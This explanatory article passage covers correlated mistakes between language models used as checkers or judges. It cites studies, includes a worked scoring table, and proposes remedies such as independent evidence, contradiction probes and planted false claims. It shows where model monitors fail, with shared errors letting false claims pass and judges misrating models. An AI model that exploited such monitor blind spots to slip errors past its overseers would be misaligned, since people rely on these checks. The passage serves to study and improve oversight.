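In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The researchers got these figures using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Errors in the models' written answers had a similar average correlation of 0.25.

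Choosing a checker from a different family, as is often recommended, reduced the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared mistakes. With one type of classifier, both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families looked slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a weak one from a different family.

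Adding more models has a limited effect for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. An error correlation of about 0.44 between each pair would produce this result if the judges were equally accurate and a supervisor averaged their scores.

### AI judges that resemble the models they judge

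Developers often use one LLM to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one LLM's answers as the answer key and comparing the resulting scores with the real ones. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate models.

Shared mistakes can produce this pattern even if the judge has no preference for its own company's style. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two other LLMs answer 70 and 90 correctly. When the judge and one of the other LLMs are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

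| | Weaker LLM | Stronger LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the judge also gives | 65 | 77 |
| Wrong answers that the judge also gives | 9 | 4 |
| Score according to the judge | 74 | 81 |

The judge marks nine of the weaker LLM's wrong answers correct because it makes the same mistakes, and it marks 13 of the stronger LLM's correct answers wrong. A developer who relied on this judge would see a gap of 7 points between the two LLMs when the real gap is 20. An override policy that replaced the stronger LLM's answers with the judge's would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

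This experiment used multiple-choice questions. Judges that grade essays or summaries may also favor writing that resembles their own. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research that found LLM judges prefer their own outputs. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure and correct the bias of each judge-model pair.

### Making a second model a useful check

A second model is more useful when it has different evidence. Suppose an LLM summarizes a company's results from a press release that misstates its revenue. Another LLM that reads the same press release will probably approve the summary, but one that reads the audited accounts can find the error. The second model should also produce its own figure before seeing the one in the summary, so that it can't copy it. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournament for this reason.

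Tests that don't depend on a model's opinion are better still. If an LLM writes a program, the company can run it on cases with known results. If an LLM quotes a law, a text search can check whether the quotation is in the statute, but not whether the law applies to the case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that improvements in reliability must come from better models or from tying answers to source documents (grounding), not from consensus.

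Some mistakes are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in ten of 100 such pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, so the contradictions alone show that the models share at least six mistakes.

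The other four mistakes stay hidden because the models reject the true statement, which makes their answers consistent. In tests of written answers, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes after the researchers corrected for models' tendency to answer yes. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to hold an output, but consistent answers don't prove that it is correct.

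A company can estimate how often its two models both miss a false claim by mixing known false claims into their normal work. If both models accept four out of 100 planted claims, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. The planted claims need to resemble the first model's real mistakes, because two models that both reject obvious falsehoods may still both accept subtle ones.
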